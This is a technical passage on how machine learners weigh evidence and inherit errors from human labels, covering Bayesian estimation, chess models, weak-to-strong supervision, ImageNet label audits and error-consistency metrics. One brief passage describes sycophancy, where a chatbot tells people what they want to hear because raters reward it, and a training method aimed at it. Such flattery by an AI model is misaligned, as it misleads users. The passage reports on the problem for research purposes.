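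estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = τₓ/(τₓ + τₚ)

Here τₓ is the precision of the measurement and τₚ the precision of the prior, and precision means 1 divided by the variance.

Suppose the nodules in a clinic average 10 mm across, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and a radiologist's measurement errors also have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The two precisions are equal, so w is 0.5. A 16 mm nodule will get an estimate of 13 mm on average, which is 3 mm too low. But across all the nodules, this bias reduces the radiologist's typical (root-mean-square) error to 2.1 mm, compared with 3 mm for someone who reports the raw measurements.

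A machine that measures the same nodules with a standard deviation of 1 mm should use a w of 0.9. Its average estimate for the 16 mm nodule would then be 15.4 mm, and its typical error would be 0.95 mm. If it copied the radiologist's weighting, its typical error would rise to about 1.6 mm. The radiologist's bias compensates for noise that the machine doesn't have, so a more precise machine should show less bias. The right amount depends on the machine's own noise, and a machine reading a blurred scan may be right to show more.

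### Testing language models

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, BayesBench, to test whether language models combine information in this way. Nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, as an image or as both. Each model also saw its earlier trials, so it could learn what values to expect.

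In one of the line-length experiments, Llama-4 Maverick's answers regressed to the mean much as people's do. A very accurate model should hardly regress at all, so the size of the effect is not a good measure of how well such a model handles uncertainty. Ma and colleagues therefore made five changes that should increase reliance on the prior, such as blurring the image or giving the model a longer history of trials, and looked at how behaviour changed. Their Bayesian Consistency Score adds a point if the fitted weight on the prior rises or stays the same and subtracts a point if it falls. A model scores zero for a change that leaves it almost ignoring the stimulus.

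The total score over three tasks can range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9, Llama-4 Maverick 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7. More accurate models generally scored higher. The score is lenient, however. A model that does not react to a change still earns the point, and one of the five changes, an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", partly tests whether the model follows instructions.

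GPT-5 Mini is an example of an accurate model that combines evidence badly. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always answering with the middle of the range scores 1. If the two errors are independent, precision weighting gives the image a weight of about 0.25%. The model gave the image more weight than that, and its answers with both sources were less accurate than they could have been with the text alone. Ma and colleagues note that they could not fully switch off this model's reasoning, which probably explains its near-perfect score on the text.

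No one appears to have published scores on this benchmark for newer models. A different benchmark with the same name, *BayesBench* by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), tests how models update their beliefs over a conversation. Two other papers from 2026 test how models combine cues. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave conflicting cues to six models that read both text and images. The models relied more on the more reliable cue, but they adjusted their reliance only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. People make a similar error when they move their criterion too little.

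*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. It measured, in log odds, how strongly each model favoured one answer over another when given an image, a misleading text, or both. If the two sources are independent, an ideal observer adds their log odds with a weight of 1 each, but none of the models did. Two gave the text 1.2 to 1.3 times the weight of the image, and another gave it only 0.68 times as much. All four were 92.5% to 94.2% accurate with a clear image and a correct text, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely have distinguished them.

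## What a machine learns from human answers

An image classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and training on human labels moves these probabilities towards the shares of people who choose each answer. Suppose a share q of radiologists would report a tumour for spots of a certain kind, and the classifier gives "tumour" the probability p. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, charges −log p when a label reads "tumour" and −log(1 − p) when it reads "no tumour". The average penalty is

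−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the output therefore approaches q, whether or not there is a tumour.

The program still has to turn its probabilities into an answer. Suppose 70% of radiologists correctly report a tumour and the other 30% miss it because their attention lapsed. A program that samples its answers from the learned probabilities will miss the tumour 30% of the time, the same rate as the radiologists. A program that always gives the most probable answer will never miss it, even though 30% of its training labels were wrong.

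A majority vote removes random error in the same way. Suppose five labellers choose between two answers, and each errs independently on 30% of items. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong, which has a probability of

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

With 15 labellers, the majority is wrong on 5% of items, and with 25 it is wrong on less than 2%. Biases that differ from person to person also largely cancel out in the vote.

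Now suppose that everyone gets one item in ten wrong. A single labeller then errs on 37% of all items, a majority vote of five labellers on 25%, and a majority vote of 25 on 12%. Adding more labellers can't bring the error rate below 10%. A model trained on their answers will almost certainly learn the shared error, because every label for those items supports it.

Voting can make answers less accurate when most people, but not all, make the same mistake. If 60% of people get an item wrong, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time. A model that samples from the learned probabilities would still be right 40% of the time, whereas one that gives the most probable answer would always be wrong. People seem to share errors on difficult categories. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one expert's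 label beats the average of ten crowd workers' labels when the classes are very similar.

### Outplaying the players in the data

Chess is a good test of whether a model can outperform the people it imitates, because ratings measure a player's skill separately from how closely its moves match people's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received the games as text, with no rules, no picture of the board and no score for good moves. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

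The results depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network samples moves with the probabilities it has learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the best players it was trained on.

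Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best player if every player is equally likely to supply the move for any given position. The learned distribution is then the average of the players' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. Sampling at a low temperature can exceed this limit because it favors the most probable moves. For example, a terrible player might pick the best of 30 legal moves 10% of the time and otherwise move at random. The best move then has a probability of 13% and every other move has 3%, so a network that learns this distribution and always plays the most probable move will play perfectly.

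The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the network also played Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

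Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players' errors are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the data from stronger players, which supports this explanation, though three networks are thin evidence. The two successful networks also reached about the same level, so the networks' small size may be part of the limit. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

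Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent errors more directly. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, with the false beliefs independent across experts. When each expert knew 20% of the facts, a small language model trained on text from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

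Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may fail. A model can still outperform each individual if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose nine out of ten people believe a legal myth and the tenth is a lawyer. If all ten write about the topic equally often, the myth makes up 90% of the data. The lawyer would have to write more than nine times as often as each of the others for the correct answer to become the most probable. A model might also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

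### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI looked at the problem from the other side and asked what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were concerned with future systems whose work people cannot fully check. As a stand-in for the human supervisor they used a small model, which they trained on correct labels and then used to label new examples. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels alone. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling on its performance. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

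PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a stronger network in sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The stronger network scored 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and its own score with correct labels, a PGR of 42%.

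Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, which are long out of date. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

The students also copied mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15% of the gap on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that moment.

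Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping label accuracy fixed. When they flipped labels at random, students became far more accurate than the labels. When the errors came from a simpler model that the student could imitate exactly, students improved little on their supervisor. In an extreme version, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, making it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A training method that rewards students for trusting their own confident answers achieved about 80% on the original questions but less than 5% on these.

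In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the errors. Burns and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because language models learn from huge amounts of human text and may be able to predict human errors much more easily than a smaller model's errors.

### Theory since 2023

Later theory helps explain why the kind of error matters so much. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier work:

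student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how far the student's answers depart from the teacher's, and ε is a remainder. The inequality guarantees an improvement only when the misfit exceeds ε, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly, and therefore has zero misfit, has no guarantee of improving. The earlier proofs also often assume that the student can represent the correct rule.

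In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits, for a simple class of students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels. The student inherits the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's squared error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. By the same logic, a radiologist whose errors are unrelated to the image may be a better teacher than an equally accurate one who always misses nodules behind the heart.

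Comparing supervisors does not reveal an error they share. If two radiologists both measure every nodule as 3 mm too small, their measurements look the same as they would if both were accurate and the nodules were 3 mm smaller. Li and Cai prove that a developer may be unable to tell which supervisor to rely on more, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Some correct labels solve this problem, and the number needed depends on how the supervisors differ, not on the size of the student's representation. For radiologists, such labels might come from biopsies.

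A supervisor that is itself a trained model can turn random errors in its training data into systematic ones. The noise affects the parameters the model learns, so it makes the same mistake each time it labels the same image. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student and a teacher of equal capacity in linear regression. The student beats the teacher only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, because it learns too little from fewer and reproduces the teacher's noise with more. They cite a large study of language models that found the same pattern, in which extra teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage. More labels therefore help when different people make independent errors, but they can hurt when they all come from one fixed model.

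Several proposed remedies limit how closely the student fits its labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against excessive training, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses how stopping early keeps a student from imitating too many mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes dealing with biased teachers and data by retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That should help when the student's more confident answers are also more accurate, but a student can also be very confident about an error that all its labels share.

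*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a different approach to errors such as sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear because they rate such answers highly. During training, the model receives a description of the evaluator whose ratings it is learning from. In use, it receives a description of an ideal evaluator instead. The method seems best suited to biases that someone has already noticed and can describe.

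### What vote shares measure

A soft label records the share of people who chose each answer. The CIFAR-10H dataset provides soft labels for 10,000 photographs, the test set of the CIFAR-10 collection. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten kinds of object or animal, and 47 to 63 people labeled it. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) gives a total of 511,400 labels and an average vote share of 95.44% for the most popular answer.

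Soft labels keep information that a single label loses. If 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, it probably looks somewhat like both. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which introduced the CIFAR-10H dataset, reports that networks gave better probabilities for new images after extra training on soft labels than after extra training on single labels.

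Vote shares might also offer a way to measure the Bayes error without building an ideal observer. If η is the true probability that an image belongs to the first of two classes, the Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all images. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it by using the vote share in place of η.

The method is valid if each vote is a random draw from the true probabilities, but people may not vote that way. If a film has a 70% chance of showing a tumour and every labeller is an ideal observer, they all answer "tumour", and the estimated error is 0% when it should be 30%. The vote shares would be right if labellers matched probabilities, each answering "tumour" with a 70% chance, but the experiments of Murray and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for practised observers. Lapses can also make the estimate too high.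 If 30% of labellers miss a plainly visible tumour through lapses, the estimated error is 30% when it should be 0%.

Estimates of the Bayes error also miss errors that everyone shares. Suppose again that everyone is wrong on one item in ten and that people err independently on 30% of the others, while an ideal observer would make no errors. With many labellers, the estimated Bayes error is 27%, all of it from the independent errors. The items everyone gets wrong add nothing because the votes on them are unanimous. The true Bayes error is zero and the majority's error rate is 10%, so the estimate is not a good guide to either.

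On CIFAR-10 the estimate is too high. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that it exceeds the error rate of a Vision Transformer classifier, which was wrong on only 0.05% of images in a two-class version of the test set. A shortage of votes cannot explain the discrepancy, because Ushio and colleagues prove that having few votes per image makes the estimate too low on average.

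Their explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different procedures. The makers of CIFAR-10 found the photographs by searching the internet for each class name and then shrank them, so the original labels partly reflect the full-size pictures. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures, but so does the classifier, and its low error rate suggests that those pictures contain information many labellers missed. Ushio and colleagues mention that an error rate below the Bayes error can be a sign that a model trained on the test images. If the Bayes error is estimated from the answers of uncertain people, a model that has not trained on the test images but classifies them more accurately than those people could come under the same suspicion.

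The estimate also fails when the machine has information that the labellers lacked, such as a patient's earlier scans. The vote shares then describe the labellers' uncertainty about a single film, and the machine's task is easier than theirs was.

Ushio and colleagues propose correcting the shares against true labels, so that about 70% of the images with a corrected share of 70% belong to the class. This property, called calibration, is not enough on its own, because giving every image the overall frequency of the class is perfectly calibrated but would put the Bayes error at 50% for two equally common classes. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which adjusts the shares while keeping the images in the same order. With enough data, it gives the correct Bayes error if the original shares rank the images correctly. Shared errors break this condition, because an image that everyone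 gets wrong ends up at the wrong end of the ranking.

### Auditing the labels of ImageNet

Errors in human labels also distort test scores, since a model that gives the right answer loses a point whenever the label is wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined how often this happens. They tested a large classifier called ViT-3B on 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which earlier reviewers had listed acceptable answers. For 676 photographs, the model's answer was not on the list, and a panel of five people reviewed each of these.

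The panel decided that 298 of these apparent mistakes, or 44%, were correct or unclear answers, or had a faulty original label. In one case the classifier answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of its taxis, which matched the car's model and number plate design. The remaining 378 were real mistakes, and the panel rated about 40% of them as major errors that would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

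On 1,000 of the photographs, Vasudevan and colleagues compared the models with the best human labeller from an earlier study. With corrected labels, the person scored 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8% and another classifier, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. The gap between the person and ViT-3B is only four images, too few to show which is better. The person did slightly better than both models on objects and clearly worse on animals and other organisms.

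An audit that starts from a model's apparent mistakes can miss a wrong label that the model has learned to repeat. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed a wrong label if all the models repeated it. Volkov and colleagues avoided this problem by having trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

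Their results suggest that models trained on ImageNet learn some of its labelling errors. On images with a correct original label, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, is right about 97% of the time, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, is right 81% of the time. On the 4,150 images that have a wrong original label but do show an object from some ImageNet class, EVA-02 is right 34% of the time and GPT-5.4 44%. EVA-02 agrees with the original labels so often that it must have repeated the wrong label on at least a third of these images.

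With 1,000 classes to choose from, that much agreement is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it may come from images that look like the wrong class, which could mislead a labeller and a classifier separately. The comparison between the two models may also favour GPT-5.4, because the annotators could see suggestions from similar models while they checked their work.

People also made the new labels, so those labels can contain shared errors too. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and identifying what a photograph shows sometimes requires outside evidence. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually showed a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the viper. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

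Wrong labels are especially common among the images that are hardest for models. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new annotations to check the 1,892 validation images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Researchers often build difficult tests from the images that existing models fail, which collects labelling errors along with hard images. A model that scores higher on such a test may just be better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

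## Testing whether machines and people make the same errors

The ImageNet classifier EVA-02 repeats so many of the original labellers' mistakes that chance is an unlikely explanation. Most comparisons are less clear, because two systems that are usually right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. A test for shared errors therefore has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

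The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree more often than chance predicts. It considers only whether each answer was right. Let c_obs be the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

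c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the two systems are right and wrong on exactly the same items. A κ of 0 means that they are both right or both wrong only as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that this happens less often than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a machine classify the same 100 images and each get 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both to be wrong on 4, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.68. Suppose they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, which makes the observed agreement 0.84. Then κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

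### Why very accurate machines score low

Now suppose the machine gets 98 of the 100 images right, and the person also gets the other two wrong. A machine this accurate can't share more errors with the person. The two agree on 82 images, the 80 that the person gets right and the 2 that both get wrong. They would be expected to agree on 78.8 by chance, so κ is 0.032/0.212, or about 0.15. An 80% accurate machine would have the same κ if it shared only about a third of its errors with the person.

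Error consistency penalises superhuman accuracy. A machine that is never wrong scores exactly 0 against anyone who makes errors, and a developer who corrects a machine's mistakes can expect its score to fall even if every remaining mistake is one that people make. Scores are also limited for machines that are much less accurate than people. A machine that is right half the time can score at most 0.4 against a person who is right 80% of the time.

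*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) deals with this by calculating the highest score that any set of answers could achieve on a benchmark. Without that figure, a low score is hard to interpret. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a model that judges whether two shapes are the same object seen from different angles. The model was 96.18% accurate and scored 0.01 and 0.08 with two groups of people, which the paper presents as evidence that it does not capture human errors. That may well be right, but against people who were 80% accurate, this model could have scored at most 0.27.

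### Early results with image classifiers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.62 between two networks, but was close to zero between a network and a person.

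They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. Its errors were no more like people's than those of an ordinary network called ResNet-50. CORnet-S scored 0.066 with people and ResNet-50 scored 0.068, while the two networks scored 0.711 with each other.

Differences in accuracy don't fully explain such gaps. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Those accuracies limit κ to about 0.56, so a network could still have matched the 0.48 that people reached with each other.

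A later, larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, blurred photographs and pictures with added noise, and tested 52 models on the same images. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but they still made different errors from people. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to the human pattern of errors. Noisy Student, trained on a comparable number of images, was more accurate than people overall, but its error consistency with them was poor.

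On five of the 17 image sets, where people were more accurate than the models, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On the other 12, where the models were more accurate, error consistency did not rise with a model's accuracy. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the highest possible error consistency rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as the model moves further above them.

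All these models are now old. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about pictures, and the best agreed with the human consensus at a κ of about 0.4. A single participant agreed with the others at 0.51 and 0.63 in two viewing conditions, but at 0.37 and 0.39 in two conditions with brief viewing. Whether 0.4 counts as human-like therefore depends on how long people can look at the picture.

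### What a score means and how precise it is

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ in terms of copying. In their model, the machine copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images picked at random, and responds independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so in the first example above the machine behaves as if it copied half of the person's results.

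If their accuracies differ, the score also depends on the mismatch. For a person with accuracy p,

κ = share copied × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − c_exp)

The 98% accurate machine can copy at most 10% of the results of an 80% accurate person, because copying more would raise its error rate above 2%. Multiplying this 10% by the second factor, 0.32/0.212 or about 1.5, gives the same limit of 0.15 as before.

When people are right on exactly half of the images, 2p(1 − p) and 1 − c_exp both equal 0.5, however accurate the machine is. The second factor is then 1, and κ equals the share copied. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend testing on images that people get right half the time, so that a difference in accuracy alone doesn't make a machine look less human.

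This makes scores easier to interpret but does not remove the limit on how high very accurate machines can score. A machine that is still 98% accurate on such images can copy at most 4% of the human results, so it can score at most 0.04. For practical experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule of thumb of keeping accuracies around 75%, and never above 90%, with at least 1,000 trials for each person or model.

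They ask for so many trials because estimates of κ are noisy. They simulated pairs of classifiers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. Halving the width takes about four times as many images, which is easy for a machine but tedious for a person.

Klein and colleagues then reanalyzed the 2021 data and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random, with replacement, and recalculating the scores each time. The main finding, that people are more consistent with each other than models are with people, still held. Part of that gap is to be expected, though, because people are also closer to each other in accuracy than models are to people.

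Most of the finer distinctions between models were unreliable, and every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The ranking as a whole was more stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the resampled ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have been the second best. A developer who chooses the more "human-like" of two neighbouring models on such a list may therefore be choosing at random.

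### Noise in the human answers

Comparing a machine with one person's answers also means comparing it with that person's lapses. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, had 45 people classify outline drawings made from photographs, and showed every drawing twice, as in the double-pass method. Error consistency was only 0.54 between a person's first and second answers, and 0.31 between two different people. So a machine that scored 0.31 with a person would be more than halfway to that person's consistency with themselves.

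Current models repeat their own errors more often. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, three times each on following paths through an image. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42% to 74% of cases. The task differs from classifying drawings, so these figures are not directly comparable with the human ones, but they show that most of the models' errors on this task are systematic.

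Because human answers vary, even a perfect model of human behaviour cannot predict all of them. If eight out of ten people call an image a lion and two call it a truck, no single answer can agree with more than 80% of them. The noise ceiling is the best score that a model of human answers could reach given this disagreement. Researchers usually estimate it by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the others. This estimate tends to be slightly too low, because a majority of a few people is itself noisy. Including the person's own answer in the majority gives an estimate that is slightly too high.

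Average agreement between two people is a lower benchmark than the noise ceiling. If 80% of people say "lion" and 20% say "truck", two people picked at random agree only 68% of the time, while a model that always says "lion" agrees with 80% of people. A model can therefore outscore the typical person just by giving the most common answer. Pairs can also differ widely from the average. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, error consistency between two people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across the 45 pairs of ten observers.

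Alvarez and Konkle propose to deal with noise by comparing how hard each image is, rather than whether a single answer to it was right. For a network, they use the decision margin, which is the score the network gives the correct category minus the highest score it gives any wrong category. The margin is large for easy images and negative for images the network gets wrong. People do not report such scores, so for them Alvarez and Konkle use the share of correct answers to each image. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation between the two sets of values.

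Averaging greatly reduces noise. The correlation between two people's results was 0.33 with one answer per drawing and 0.43 with the average of two. The estimated correlation without noise is about 0.6, which is 0.33 divided by 0.55, the correlation between a person's own first and second results. For the whole group, the share of people who got each drawing right the first time correlated at 0.937 with the share who got it right the second time.

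When Alvarez and Konkle applied the new measure to the 2020 data, agreement among people rose sharply and overtook agreement among networks. Agreement between networks and people rose only slightly. Noise in the human data had therefore hidden how much people have in common, and the gap between people and those networks was larger than it had seemed.

This measure suits very accurate machines better than κ does, because a network that is never wrong can still score well by having smaller margins on the images that people find hard. But it requires the network's internal scores, which the developers of commercial models may not release. It also compares the machine with an average person, so a hospital could not use it to check whether a machine misses the same nodules as a particular radiologist. A network that ranked every image exactly as people do could still score below 1, because the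 share of human answers that are correct cannot rise above 100%, while a margin can keep growing.

### Wrong answers and levels of difficulty

Error consistency treats two systems as agreeing when both misclassify the same picture, even if one takes a bear for a cat and the other takes it for a book. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare the problem to an exam. Two students who fail the same question may have little in common, but if they repeatedly choose the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be misleading.

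Misclassification agreement measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong. It corrects for chance as κ does. Suppose a person and a machine are both wrong on 50 images and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them, or 40%, when 10% would be expected by chance. Misclassification agreement is then (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

Comparing the wrong answers that machines and people give is useless when there are only two possible answers. If a machine and a person are both wrong about whether an X-ray shows a tumour, they must have given the same answer. The comparison also becomes unreliable for very accurate machines, because a machine that makes 20 errors on 1,000 images leaves at most 20 shared errors to compare.

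The choice of test images also affects the result. A blur of a certain width and a certain amount of noise have no common unit, so averaging over several kinds of distortion can mix mild conditions with severe ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* puts them all on one scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. It converts each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%, and then calculates

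score = (average logit with the distortion − average logit without it) / standard deviation without it

People were about 89% accurate on the undistorted images, a logit of 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers human accuracy to 50%, a logit of 0, therefore scores about −7.6, whether it is blur, noise or low contrast.

The scores fell into four groups, ranging from those for nearly undistorted images to those for images that people could identify only by guessing. The study excluded the last group because nothing can be learned from comparing two systems that are both guessing. It then compared 31 models with people on mildly and severely distorted images. The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers (a newer design that relates patches across the whole image) and vision-language models, which learn from images and text together.

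Vision-language models were among the most human-like on both mild and severe distortions. Convolutional networks were about as human-like on mild distortions but far less so on severe ones, where their error consistency with people dropped almost to zero for blur and noise. Vision transformers were the least human-like on mild distortions but about level with the vision-language models on severe ones. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

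These results show that a model's resemblance to people can depend on how difficult the images are. But images that are equally difficult for people may not be equally difficult for a machine, so the limits on κ still apply. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models, which may partly explain their low scores on mild distortions. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) looks at the order in which people find things difficult rather than at κ. Several models came close to human accuracy on photographs of everyday objects, but only CoCa, another model trained on images and text, reproduced the human order.

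### Images that make two models disagree

Controversial stimuli, which researchers create to make two models give different answers, provide a stricter test than ordinary photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to four image classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Earlier work had suggested that such training makes classifiers more like human vision.

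For each image, Reznik and colleagues gave two of the classifiers different targets, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". A program searched an image generator's possible outputs for a picture that made each classifier confident in its own target. The generator kept the pictures object-like, so that people would have something to recognise. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of targets and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two targets, with ten people judging each image.

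The classifiers agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images that targeted them; guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted each person's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, which is the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Disagreement among people therefore does not explain the classifiers' low agreement with them. Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

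Part of this result follows from the design. The two targeted classifiers always disagree, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are as a group. But the individual scores could have varied widely. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. So the experiment shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others were.

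Targeting a classifier also lowers its score because the search exploits that classifier's own peculiarities. Testing each of the four classifiers on images that targeted two of the others was fairer, and there they agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more robust classifiers that were not used to create the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted misleading changes matched people no better than the others did.

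The 14-percentage-point gap is the study's best evidence of a general difference between these classifiers and people. It may be smaller on ordinary photographs, though, because images that divide two robust classifiers are likely to be difficult for similar ones. Nobody has searched in the same way for images that target one particular person, and Reznik and colleagues point out that such a search might reveal peculiarities in people too.

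These images also differ from photographs in having no correct answer. A generated blend of a lion and a garbage truck does not really show either, so an accuracy target does not apply to it. The experiment instead measures how well classifiers predict human judgement.

### What shared errors reveal about strategy

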